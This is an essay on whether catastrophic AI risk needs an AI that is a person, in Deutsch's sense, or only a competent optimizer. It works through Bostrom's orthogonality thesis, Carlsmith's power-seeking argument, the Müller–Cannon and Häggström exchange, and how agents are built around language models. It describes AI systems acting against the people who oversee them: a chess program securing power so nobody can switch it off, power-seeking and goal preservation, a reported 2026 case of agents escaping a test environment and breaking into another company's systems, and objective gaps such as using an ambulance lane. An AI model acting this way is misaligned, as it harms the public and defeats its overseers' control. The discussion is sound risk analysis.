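# Does catastrophic AI risk require a person, or only competent optimization?

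## What the critics mean by a person, and what others mean by intelligence

Many researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence could one day kill people on a vast scale or take control of the future from humans. Others think this fear rests on a mistake about what a mind is. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who founded the theory of quantum computation, has made an influential criticism of this kind. He holds that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a program with the whole range of human thought, would be a person. He considers any lesser AI a tool, and thinks people already know how to make tools acceptably safe.

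His opponents reply that a system need not be a person to be dangerous. It might only need to be good at optimizing, which means reliably bringing about outcomes that rank high on some criterion, in varied conditions and despite obstacles. Whether this reply works depends a good deal on what "person" and "intelligence" mean, and the two camps use these words differently.

### Deutsch's account of a person

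Deutsch set out his account in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), a book about how knowledge grows, and applied it to AI a year later in the essay "Creative Blocks", available in abridged form from the Oxford Martin School (2012). A universal computer can, given the right program and enough time and memory, perform any computation that any other computer can. Deutsch adds that, as a matter of physics, it can also simulate the behavior of any physical object as finely as one likes. Since brains are physical objects, he concludes that some program would make an ordinary computer do what a brain does, so AGI must be possible.

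This shows that the program exists but not how to write it, as Deutsch acknowledges. In a dialogue with the psychologist Steven Pinker, which Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he says that the real problem is to create the knowledge that would go into the program. In 2012 he thought that AGI research had made no progress in six decades. In 2025, with language models in daily use around the world, he told the hosts of Sana's podcast interview *David Deutsch* that he still saw no sign of AGI. He is waiting for a theory, in a book or a paper, that explains general intelligence well enough for someone to program it. Elsewhere he has given evidence from machines a little more weight. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that a test proposed by Sam Altman, the head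 of OpenAI, would convince him if a future model solved quantum gravity and could explain why it picked that problem and how it reached the solution.

Deutsch thinks a single ability, creating explanations, separates people from everything else. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he illustrates it with early humans copying one another's skills. Someone cuts a groove in a piece of wood and gathers dry kindling to put in it. If the task is at all complex, a watcher who copies only the movements will fail. The watcher has to guess what each step is for, then notice and correct the wrong guesses. Deutsch takes this pattern of conjecture and criticism from the philosopher Karl Popper, and he thinks it produces all new knowledge. He reserves the word "thinking" for it and calls every being that does it a person, whatever the being is made of. He writes in the Oxford Martin School text that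 defining personhood by carbon content would be racist.

Deutsch also calls people "universal explainers", beings that can in principle understand anything that can be understood. He thinks every person is one and nothing else is, with no halfway cases among animals. When Patel, in the interview *David Deutsch*, described a cat that works out how to open a door by jumping onto the handle, Deutsch answered that a sophisticated enough program in the cat's genes would produce the same behaviour without creativity. He also argues that an AGI could not be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond ants. Brains are already universal computers, he says, so the only hardware differences are speed and memory, and people can add to both with the same technology that an AGI would run on. Patel doubted that anyone can expand a human brain so easily. His doubt seems fair, because even if two minds can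 in principle understand the same things, one might do so years earlier.

Producing something new is not enough for creativity in this sense. Pinker called ChatGPT "pretty creative" on the strength of a poem about electrons. Deutsch called this a matter of how people use words, then replied that even a calculator can produce a number nobody has seen before. A passage from his full 2012 essay, discussed on the forum LessWrong in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, explains the difference. A programmer can specify an ordinary program, such as one that converts temperatures, by listing the right output for each input. But if the task is to explain dark matter, a programmer who lists the acceptable explanations beforehand has already created them, so a program that later prints one has explained nothing new. On this argument, nobody can specify explanatory creativity by its outputs.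 One reader objected that a programmer could still write down a test, such as agreement with the astronomical data, without knowing what would pass it, and Deutsch's passage does not rule that out.

A person in Deutsch's sense also chooses and revises aims. He contrasts this with chess programs, where, he writes, every improvement since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the search more and more narrowly to moves likely to reach a fixed goal. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also decline to play, choose the most interesting continuation mid-game, or invent another game. Its objectives would be ideas like any others, which it could criticize and replace.

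Deutsch concludes from this that nobody can have a creative servant. Pinker objected that if goals are independent of intelligence, a powerful computer might have no wish to be free and could happily work for people forever. Deutsch answered that he wouldn't call such a machine general: "If we want it to be creative, then it can't be obedient." He argued that no one can tell in advance what knowledge a problem will require (someone in 1900 who wanted electricity would not have known to study uranium), so a machine barred from some ideas will eventually reach a dead end. He said the same of a machine that can't change its values, because choosing between lines of research takes values. Pinker accepted the point about knowledge but did not see why it should apply to goals. He said a thermostat has a goal, in the sense that it works to close the gap between the current state and a set one. Deutsch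 called that an example of a non-creative system. Perhaps so, but he didn't estimate how far a system with fixed goals could get before the dead end, and that affects how dangerous it could be.

Together, these claims form what might be called a thick conception of intelligence, in which being generally intelligent means creating explanations, revising one's own goals and being a person. It follows that present AI is not a weak or early form of AGI. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, a Cambridge talk by Deutsch and Siskin, lists the point that AI, considered as a program, is the opposite of AGI. Deutsch told Sana much the same about language models, though he likes them and reckons he writes perhaps twice as fast with their help.

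### Two conclusions about safety

Deutsch draws separate conclusions about the safety of AGIs and of AI that is not AGI, and the two are easy to confuse.

He writes in the 2019 essay that AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are". Some will be criminals, he argues, but members of an open society have no inherent tendency to violence, and the way to avoid a robot apocalypse is to give AGIs full rights and the same cultural membership as humans. He considers it slavery to cripple an AGI's thinking so that it must obey, and in the dialogue with Pinker he names a slave revolt as the most plausible route to an AI doom. He is fairly confident that society can manage the danger. He guesses that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society, and he expects the people who build the first AGI to have a stake in civilization and to know that they are doing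 something new. He is also unpersuaded by a standard example in the literature on AI risk, a mind that turns the planet into paperclips. He thinks such a mind would be bad at conquest, because a person whose creativity has been forced into one monomaniacal channel gets worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties.

Deutsch says much less about AI that is not AGI, because he finds the subject boring. He compares it to driverless cars. Society argues about whether the cars should kill ten times or a hundred times fewer people than human drivers do, and once it has settled on a standard, "the engineers can implement it". He allows that there may be reasonable objections to a particular kind of death that no human driver would cause, but he sees nothing deep in the problem. Every technology kills somebody, he says, and he recalls that an early steam locomotive killed a member of Parliament on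 the day of its public demonstration. He compares AGI safety research today to starship safety research, since nobody knows what the technology will be.

The objection that a system could be dangerous without being a person applies only to Deutsch's comparison of all AI short of AGI to a driverless car. Someone could make this objection and still accept everything he holds about persons, including his views on the rights and upbringing of AGIs, and give AGIs the vote. The comparison assumes that failures will be frequent and small. A target such as "ten times fewer deaths" makes sense for cars because crashes fit that pattern, so engineers can count them and improve the car between one crash and the next. The two sides dispute whether the failures of powerful AI tools would follow the same pattern.

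### Those who agree with him, and Pinker, who half agrees

Others share Deutsch's view. Brett Hall, who explains Deutsch's philosophy to a wider audience, has made a long series of videos against *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control within a few years. Writers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many readers take AI risk seriously, have restated the case. They argue that enlarging language models improves pattern recognition but will never produce a creative person, and that a real AGI would be a peer humans ought to cooperate with. They rely heavily on Deutsch's theory of knowledge, so their agreement with him adds little independent support.

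Pinker shares the optimism but rejects most of the theory behind it. He calls AGI an incoherent concept. He sees intelligence as a gadget, an algorithm or set of algorithms that solves certain problems in certain environments and fails at others. He thinks the idea of a general quantity that could be purified and put into a machine comes from a misreading of IQ tests. He sees no reason to hope that ChatGPT will one day drive a car, since driving takes other knowledge and other kinds of inference, and specialization is more efficient anyway. Deutsch replied that the chip in his washing machine is a universal computer, because general chips became cheaper than custom circuits, and he expects the same to happen with thinking.

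The two men disagree more about goals. Pinker, following the philosopher David Hume, holds that a system's goals are separate from its ability to reason. He would rather people build AIs as tools than as agents or rivals. He is calm about the risk because he sees safety as part of good engineering. He argues that brakes are part of what makes a car useful, and that an AI that doesn't serve human needs is likewise a bad product. He adds that sophisticated systems take large networks of people to build, and that ordinary institutions constrain those networks. He accepts that malevolent people might use AI to make a supervirus, and that nobody knows whether defenders would outsmart them. But he finds it preposterous that a machine would exterminate humanity to eliminate cancer.

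Deutsch said he totally agreed, so long as the subject was AI and not AGI. But Pinker reaches the conclusion without Deutsch's distinction between people and tools. He relies on the habits of engineers and institutions, so undermining that distinction would not affect his argument. He also accepts that goals and intelligence are independent, which is the premise that writers on AI risk start from.

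### Intelligence as skill

The vocabulary of people who worry about catastrophic AI risk owes most to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, particularly his paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). By intelligence Bostrom means, roughly, skill at finding means to given ends, which is often called instrumental intelligence. A system has more of it the better it predicts and plans over a wider range of tasks, whatever its ends are and whether or not it chose them. This conception is less demanding than Deutsch's because it doesn't require a system to create new explanations or revise its aims. A chess program has some instrumental intelligence, though only within chess.

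Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can, in principle, be combined with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake, not as a step towards something else. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not which ones developers will produce, so someone who accepts it can still think, as Pinker does, that sensible engineers will choose harmless goals.

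A system is goal-directed if it pursues an outcome by changing its means when circumstances change. A thermostat barely qualifies, since it can only switch one means on and off. Deutsch gives a much better example in his interview with Patel. A wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest meets a pattern of trees it has never seen, and must catch the rabbit in a way no wolf has before. Deutsch insists that the wolf creates nothing, because its genes contain a program that turns new input into suitable behaviour, but he considers this program more sophisticated than anything in robotics. So he already accepts that something can be strongly goal-directed, in conditions new to it, without being a person. This definition concerns only behaviour, and a wolf is equally dangerous to a rabbit whether or not it feels anything. It therefore applies to AGIs whether they have subjective experience, as Deutsch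 expects, or the question can never be settled, as Pinker thinks.

Finally, catastrophe means harm on the scale of mass death, or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Some sceptics set the bar higher. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, a conversation with Mounk, the AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan takes existential risk to mean wiping out humanity, and considers AI doing so about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow. The wider definition used here also includes a future in which everyone survives but nobody can correct the machines any longer. It excludes accidents and crimes of familiar size, such as the July 2026 episode that Mounk pressed Kaplan about, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

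## The argument, and the charge that it uses "intelligence" in two senses

These terms make it possible to set out the reply to Deutsch as an argument with separate steps.

1. To cause a catastrophe, a system needs only enough power to bring about outcomes that people are trying to prevent, and an aim whose pursuit would do enormous harm.
2. That power consists of four abilities: prediction (working out what would follow from different actions), search (going through possible actions to find good ones), planning (putting actions in order) and execution (carrying them out and adjusting when something goes wrong).
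3. A system can have all four, to whatever degree a catastrophe takes, without being a person.
4. People can build systems that have them to that degree.
5. Those systems can have harmful aims of the kind described.

If all five are true, a system could cause a catastrophe without being a person. Deutsch already grants part of this, since he thinks his wolf predicts and plans its way to a rabbit without being a person. He would object to the phrase "to whatever degree a catastrophe takes". On his view, a system without creativity eventually reaches a dead end, so either defeating people takes a fifth ability, explanatory creativity, or the other four can't develop far enough without it.

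### Where the premises come from

Few writers on AI risk state all five steps, and most were not answering Deutsch. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, came close to the core of the argument in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a short piece for the website Edge. *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, by AI Impacts, quotes him as saying that the main concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". By quality he meant expected utility, which is how good an action's results are on average, on whatever scale the system uses to score them, so a high-quality decision can still be terrible for the people it affects.

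Russell saw two difficulties. The scale may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down, and a capable enough system will tend to protect its own operation and acquire physical and computing resources, because these help with its assigned task. He supported the worry about the scale with a point from mathematics. A system that optimizes a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* of them, will often push the rest to extreme values. For example, a system that runs a factory to maximize output and minimize cost has no term for the state of the river, so it will dump all its waste there if doing so saves a penny. This can happen without anyone choosing a wicked aim, simply because the objective leaves something out.

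Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superhuman AI would kill everyone, also set consciousness aside. In *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they define intelligence as a reasoner's ability to predict and steer the world, whether or not its brain works like a human one. They point out that a submarine moves through water without swimming as a person does, and that a robot arm isn't defective for lacking blood. They guess that superintelligence doesn't require subjective experience, but say their argument doesn't depend on this.

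These statements don't quite answer Deutsch's position. He thinks any AGI would have experiences, but he calls lesser systems tools because they can't create explanations. Someone could agree with Russell that consciousness is irrelevant and still think that creativity is essential. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the danger with an AI that invents new technology and spreads it across the planet, which is the kind of thing Deutsch believes only a person can do.

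In a survey in *Artificial Intelligence*, the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini write that the case for catastrophic risk does not assume that AIs will become conscious, acquire personhood or have humanlike beliefs and desires. The systems only have to be very good at tasks that are useful for gaining power, and they suggest calling this "supercapability" instead of "superintelligence". Stuart Armstrong similarly thought, in *General purpose intelligence*, that "intelligence" carried too many connotations and "efficiency" would be a better word, because what matters is whether an agent achieves its goals in general situations, not what goes on inside it.

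Bales and colleagues also describe two ways AI could gain power that require less ability from any single system. Software is easy to copy, so a large population of cooperating AIs might be powerful through numbers alone. People might also hand over power voluntarily because the systems are useful, as when an army lets AI control its drones. The argument above assumes that people resist. If they don't, or if they notice too late, a system needs less ability than the premises imply.

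The most careful version of the argument is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written when he worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith uses the term APS systems for AI systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware. An advanced system outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that confer significant power, such as scientific research, military or political strategy, engineering and persuasion. A planning system makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. A strategically aware system has a model that represents, with reasonable accuracy, what the system would gain from power over humans.

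Carlsmith's argument has six steps, each conditional on the earlier ones: by 2070, people will be able to build such systems; they will have strong incentives to do so; systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy; some systems will seek power in unintended ways and do on the order of a trillion dollars of damage; this will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered; and that would be an existential catastrophe. He put the probability that all six hold at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% a year later.

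He writes that "very little will rest on the term" "intelligence". He uses it for a loose cluster of abilities in which humans exceed other species, and the cluster includes explaining and imagining, so it is not purely instrumental. But the definition of an APS system doesn't require all of these abilities. A system that was superb at persuasion and military strategy but useless at physics could qualify. Deutsch might reply that superb strategy takes creativity too, but he would have to argue this task by task.

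Carlsmith also explains why Deutsch's comparison with driverless cars might fail. When a plane crashes or a nuclear plant melts down, the damage is passive. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. An agent that seeks power would work against the people trying to stop it, whereas nothing in a car opposes an engineer's effort to reduce crashes by a factor of ten. This difference holds whether or not the agent is a person. Carlsmith is less sure of the popular analogy that superintelligent machines would be to humans as humans are to chimpanzees. He notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice.

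The premise about harmful aims is easy to overstate. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible, but *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that many readers take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", which would make benign aims a matter of luck. The reply to Deutsch requires only that some combinations of great power and harmful aims be possible, so it shows only that a catastrophe could happen without a person. To show that one is likely, someone must add a claim about the systems people will build, as Carlsmith does when he argues that safe ones are much harder to make.

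### If the system is a person

Deutsch thinks persons are manageable because one can reason with them and bring them into a culture. In a dialogue that Walker published, he told Pinker that letting an AGI join society as a person is "really the only way known" to keep something with such abilities from becoming immoral, though he admitted that the method isn't foolproof. Even if he is right that people can reason with any system that is a person, it doesn't follow that a system that isn't a person is harmless. That conclusion needs the separate claim that non-persons are too weak to do much harm. If that claim is false, Deutsch's account gives more reason to worry, because the only known way to keep a powerful mind moral works on persons.

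Deutsch's guess in the same dialogue, that at most one in 100 million children grows up to be seriously dangerous, also gives a way to estimate how safe AGIs that are persons would be. At the upper limit of that guess, about 80 of the roughly eight billion people alive now would be seriously dangerous. If people created a billion AGIs, raised each one separately, and did as well as human parents do, the expected number of seriously dangerous AGIs would be 10. If the cases are independent, the number would usually fall between 4 and 16, and the chance of none would be about *e*⁻¹⁰, or one in 22,000. But these ten would live among nearly a billion others with no wish to destroy anything, and Deutsch could fairly say that open societies already cope with dangerous people in this way.

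Software makes another case possible. Suppose that people raise one AGI and then copy it a billion times. The expected number of dangerous minds is still 10, but that average tells you little about a population of copies. There is a one in 100 million chance that all billion are dangerous, with no well-disposed AGIs to help against them. Otherwise, none is dangerous. Real copies would have different experiences and drift apart, so the truth would lie somewhere between the two cases.

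The guess concerns human children, who have human bodies and instincts and whose parents draw on very long experience of raising children. Nobody knows the rate for the first minds of a new kind. Deutsch thinks people can do better with AGIs if they take the problem seriously, and that they must change the law, including education law, before the first one arrives. A dangerous AGI might also be able to copy itself, unlike a dangerous person today, who has one body and one lifetime.

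His own worst case, the slave revolt, undermines the calculation in a different way. The one in 100 million are exceptions in a society that treats most of its children as future members. If companies keep AGIs as obedient servants, the AGIs all have the same grievance, so the cases are no longer independent and the rate for human children doesn't apply. Deutsch guesses that people will not make this mistake. But a creative worker that costs nothing to copy would be extremely valuable to its owner, and he gives little reason to expect owners to free it. Calling a system a person therefore doesn't settle whether it is safe, even for someone who accepts everything Deutsch believes about persons.

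### Müller and Cannon's objection

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) make a different objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They think the usual argument for existential risk from AI looks valid only because the word "intelligence" changes meaning partway through. They reconstruct the argument from two premises. The first, which they call the singularity claim, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. This claim goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion". The second premise is the orthogonality thesis. Together, the premises seem to show that a superintelligence might have any goal, including one that ends humanity, and that nobody could stop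 it.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true when read charitably, but that "intelligence" means something different in each. In the singularity claim, they argue, it means general intelligence. A superintelligence in this sense is something like a human mind with more of everything, and they cite Bostrom's definition of it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. In the orthogonality thesis, they say, the word means only instrumental intelligence. An argument with such a shift is invalid even if each premise is true, just as one can't infer that rivers hold money from the facts that rivers have banks and banks hold money. They add that treating instrumental intelligence as one part of general intelligence doesn't help, because orthogonality would then hold for that part, while the system that escapes control would have general intelligence.

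So they try to make the argument work with one meaning throughout. They think the orthogonality thesis becomes implausible if "intelligence" means general intelligence in both premises. Humans can reflect on their goals and revise them, sometimes for ethical reasons. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that as a poor way to spend a life, and a mind that far exceeded humans in every domain should be able to do the same. To avoid this conclusion, they write, one would have to claim that intelligent agents can't reflect on their goals, or wouldn't, or would never revise them as a result, or would revise them and not act on the revision. They reject all four claims because humans sometimes reflect, revise and act accordingly.

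Müller and Cannon are close here to Deutsch, who also thinks that a general mind can criticize its aims. Bales and colleagues answer that history is full of people who threatened large parts of humanity without examining their aims in this way. If general intelligence and dangerous goals go together often enough in humans, it is hard to see why they couldn't in machines. The standard argument requires only one powerful system that fails to reform itself, and Müller and Cannon show at most that some systems would succeed.

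Their other attempt, which matters more for the reply to Deutsch, uses instrumental intelligence in both premises. They accept that a superintelligent instrumental agent is possible. They say one already exists in a narrow sense, because DeepMind's programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero play board games better than any human. Yet nobody thinks a Go program threatens humanity. They think this is because it can't step outside its "frame", the set of things it treats as relevant. A chess program has no information about the world beyond the 64 squares, or even about what the pieces look like.

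The computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that works out that it would play better with more computing power and a secure electricity supply, and better still if nobody could switch it off. Müller and Cannon point out that such a machine has widened its frame beyond chess moves. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow an order, with a general, who must keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. A machine that can threaten humanity has to be more like the general. If it can step back far enough to see that dominating the world would help it win at Go, they ask, why would it not also see that some things are more important than winning at Go?

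Müller and Cannon illustrate this with "AlphaGo+++", an imaginary and massively improved version of the Go program. Believers in the standard argument suppose that it could have thoughts such as "I can win if I bribe my opponent, so I will rob a bank", "I cannot win if someone turns me off" and "I should kill all humans, because that would improve my chances". They also have to suppose that it could not think "winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery", "keeping a promise is better than breaking it" or "some goals are better than others". Müller and Cannon find the line between these two sets of thoughts arbitrary. They allow that there may be a continuum between strictly instrumental intelligence and unlimited reflection on goals, and that technical work might produce something in the middle, but they don't pursue the idea.

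Müller and Cannon consider two extra assumptions that might rescue the argument. The first is that no goal is better than any other, so even a superintelligence couldn't find a better one. But then, they say, people who warn of existential risk could call extinction bad only by their own ethics, and would have to state and defend this relativism explicitly. The second is that a machine might see that its goal is wrong and feel no motivation to change it. They call this a possibility and ask whether moral insight without motivation can really occur. They also observe that with this assumption the argument would no longer need orthogonality. That is a large admission, because it means the danger could remain even without the premise they spend most of the paper attacking.

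Müller and Cannon conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument for existential risk from superintelligent AI, not that AI is safe. If orthogonality holds for instrumental intelligence, they write, the main issue is "highly capable instrumental AI" that could do significant damage if people designed or used it badly, and perhaps this is a catastrophic risk. They distinguish catastrophic risk, meaning very large and lasting damage, from the narrower existential risk of human extinction. The definition of catastrophe used here includes mass death, so they leave open much of what the reply to Deutsch asserts. They also say that they may be wrong and that the stakes make the question worth investigating.

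### Häggström's reply and Müller's answers

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström denies that there are two kinds of intelligence to confuse. He says he would be hard-pressed to name any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal, and until someone names one, he sees no reason to treat general intelligence as anything more than broad instrumental intelligence.

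He then goes through Müller and Cannon's four ways of blocking reflection. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, since otherwise it wouldn't be superintelligent. He also agrees that it would act on whatever goals it ended up with, because in AI theory a system's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He considers it an open question how often it would reflect, but argues that reflecting would almost never lead it to change its final goal.

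He imagines an AI whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips, and supposes that something prompts it to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a standard to compare the two, and because it hasn't changed its goal yet, it judges them by which would lead to more paperclips. Almost always, that is its present goal, so it keeps it. Writers on AI risk call this preservation of one's current goal "goal integrity", and they include it among the intermediate aims that nearly any final goal favours.

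Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximizer and can read its code. The captor offers to build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise, if the maximizer adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximizer refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. The maximizer calculates which option yields more paperclips and rewrites its goal. It has revised a final goal after reflection, using only instrumental reasoning.

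Häggström argues that the list of thoughts closed to AlphaGo+++ depends on an ambiguity. A thought can be accessible to a system in the weak sense that the system can consider whether the thought is true, or in the strong sense that it can conclude that the thought is true. A superintelligence could certainly consider whether promises are worth keeping. Whether it would conclude that keeping them is better depends on what "better" means, and for a machine that cares only about winning at Go, the number of promises kept makes no difference. A more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. Häggström thinks ethical thoughts might be closed to the Go machine in the same way, because they are false by its own standard.

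One could object that "better" doesn't mean "better by my own standard". Häggström accepts that his argument about paperclips fails if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and anyone who discovers them is moved to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order, since philosophers dispute all three parts. He concedes that his case is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a stable final goal like paperclip production is possible, which the Tall Order would rule out.

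Even then humans might not be safe. If objective morality demanded as much pleasure as possible, a machine that obeyed it might turn all available matter, including human brains, into whatever arrangement feels pleasure most efficiently. Häggström doubts the Tall Order but gives it some probability, so he thinks it lowers the risk without removing it. He estimates the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at roughly 10%.

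Häggström's picture suits a machine with an explicit score and is less convincing about people. He suggests that human flexibility about goals may be a symptom of confusion, since people lack clear insight into what they ultimately want. Deutsch holds nearly the opposite, that a mind unable to change its values eventually gets stuck. Häggström shows that reasoning alone gives a machine with a fixed standard and great ability no motive to replace that standard, but he doesn't show that Deutsch is wrong.

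Müller has defended the paper on the forum LessWrong, under the user name VCM, in replies to readers rather than to Häggström. Asked about a system with purely instrumental intelligence, he wrote that it "would be very limited". He thinks it would have to be fairly general to become an existential risk, and that this much generality would exclude orthogonality. He also stressed that the paper was about existential risk, not the milder claim that AI, like most technologies, can be dangerous.

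Two of his other answers weaken the original charge. VCM restated the argument more formally: if there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent system that is out of human control and can have any goals, there is an existential risk; there is such a prospect; therefore there is such a risk. This version is plainly valid. His remaining doubt is about the truth of a premise, namely whether any one system could both escape control and have any goal. He also accepted that the paper had assumed superintelligent AI would definitely be out of control, and that the argument might not require this.

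When a reader asked what reflection on goals would lead to, VCM replied more tentatively that one might assume the results would not be random. In another comment he admitted that he and Cannon had no theory of normative judgment to offer. But even if a machine's reflection always led to the same goals, those goals could be terrible for humans. Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, raises a middle possibility in which reflection carries goals towards a limited number of end points, and safety researchers have to start the machine near a good one. The orthogonality thesis would then be false, but that would not make machines safe.

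### Where the burden falls

The five-step argument doesn't contain the word "intelligence", so it can't use the word in two senses. It refers throughout to the same power, made up of the same four abilities. Carlsmith's argument mostly avoids the word too, and Bales and colleagues note that even the argument for an intelligence explosion can do without it. Following the philosopher David Chalmers, they explain that the argument works for any ability that contributes to its own growth. If skill at designing AI systems leads to better designers, that skill could grow explosively, and correlated abilities, such as scientific research, could grow too. Whether the gains would be proportionate is a separate question, and they don't think either side has made a fully convincing case.

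The remaining objection is that instrumental ability is too limited to threaten anyone on a vast scale. The reply to Deutsch drops general intelligence, so it has to support Müller and Cannon's first premise, or at least a milder form of it, using only prediction, search, planning and execution. Müller and Cannon were right that more skill at chess will never make a chess program a threat.

But their explanation conflates two ways of stepping back, considering more means and questioning the end. Suppose that a chess program's model of the world includes the building it runs in, with the power switch and the person beside it, and that its possible actions include sending messages. A good enough search will then find plans that involve the switch, because some of them score well under the same scoring rule as before. The line between the two lists of thoughts therefore isn't arbitrary, because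 a fact about electricity changes which plan scores highest, while a fact about honour doesn't unless honour is already part of the score.

Müller could still ask whether real machines are like this. Writing as VCM, he said that people who use instrumental intelligence as their image of AI should give a more detailed account of the machines now being built, not just the standard theory of rational choice. That was a fair demand in 2021, and the imaginary chess program doesn't meet it. There is now at least one relevant case. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. They went well beyond the frame of the test, and Deutsch would not call them persons. The harm was far short of a catastrophe, so the episode is evidence only that a system can widen its frame without being a person in Deutsch's sense.

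Häggström's reply works against Müller and Cannon but not against Deutsch. Häggström assumes a superintelligence with every human cognitive ability and asks whether it would keep its goal. Deutsch would answer that anything with all those abilities is a universal explainer, hence a person, and that nobody could make it single-minded without damaging its creativity. To avoid that dispute, the five-step argument must assume something less than a superintelligence. How much less matters a great deal, because a system that only recombines what people already know might or might not be able to defeat them.

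## How a system can optimize competently without being a person

Any system that reliably brings about outcomes needs a way to choose actions that lead to them. The simplest design has four parts. A criterion ranks outcomes as better or worse. A model predicts what would follow from each action. A search compares the predictions for the available actions. Finally, the system carries out the best action it found and uses the result to correct its model. Planning, which is a separate step in the five-step argument, is the same search applied to sequences of actions.

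The rule that connects these parts is "choose the action with the highest expected score". Written out, the system picks the action *a* for which this sum is largest:

Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Here *o* ranges over the possible outcomes, P(*o* | *a*) is the model's probability of outcome *o* if the system takes action *a*, and U(*o*) is the criterion's score for that outcome.

Suppose a program picks the route with the lowest expected travel time for a delivery van. The bridge takes 30 minutes on a clear day and 90 in a jam, and the estimated chance of a jam is 20%, so the expected time is 42 minutes. The ring road always takes 40, so the program sends the van that way. Then a traffic report lowers the estimated chance of a jam to 5%, the expected time over the bridge falls to 33 minutes, and the program switches. Although nobody wrote an instruction about bridges, the program pursues the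 same outcome by different means when circumstances change, so it is goal-directed in the sense used here.

A third route takes 25 minutes but uses a lane reserved for ambulances. If the criterion includes only travel time, the program will choose it. Russell described this gap with his factory and river. A better model or a wider search would only make the program better at finding such routes.

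Nothing in this procedure creates an explanation or revises an aim. The program has no step for evaluating whether minutes are what matters. Deutsch would therefore call it a tool, correctly by his own definition, but that definition doesn't determine how well the procedure can work.

### When nobody writes down the score

Most of the AI systems that worry people today contain no explicit score like the van's. A language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of text, then trained further to adjust how it responds. Developers use a score during training, but the finished network runs without it. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, separates external optimization, which concerns the function that training rewards, from internal optimization, which concerns whatever function the network itself learns to optimize.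 A network could do well on the external score through a large collection of habits, without optimizing anything internally, and Thorstad notes that not everyone expects artificial agents to be internal optimizers.

When the criterion is a trained disposition, it summarizes what the system reliably tends towards. People can't read it from the code, so they have to infer it from behaviour, including behaviour in situations that training didn't cover. It may also rank outcomes inconsistently, and then the expected-score rule describes the system only roughly.

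This can make a system safer than the van program, because a disposition can include things nobody thought to write down. Salib and Goldstein (2025), in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, argue that language models learn mostly by imitating people, so their goals tend to resemble human goals. They see no sign that gains in reasoning have turned these models into maximizers of any kind. But they add that newer reasoning models get a second phase of training that rewards long chains of reasoning for reaching correct answers in fields where a computer can check them, such as mathematics. This phase resembles how DeepMind trained AlphaZero, and they think it may cause human-like goals to drift.

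A system's trained disposition also determines how it interprets a written instruction. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) describes asking OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model listed sensible strategies, but it refused when he asked whether it would consider giving every living human tumours to speed up the research, a scenario Russell had used as a warning. A program scored only on the speed of the cure would have had no reason to refuse. The test is weak evidence about how the model would act, since Thorstad only asked what it would do. It does show that an instruction to a language model works differently from a scoring function, because the model fills in much of what people usually mean.

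By itself, a language model produces text and stops. To turn it into an agent, a developer writes a fairly simple program around it. The program gives the model a text containing the task and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a file editor or a command line. The model outputs text that names a tool and what to do with it. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the text and gives the whole text back to the model. This repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is finished or the program reaches a limit.

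Suppose a model has to repair software that fails a test. It first replies with a command that runs the test. The error message points to a line in a file. The model requests the file, changes the line and runs the test again, but gets a different error. It undoes the change and tries another, and after several rounds the test passes.

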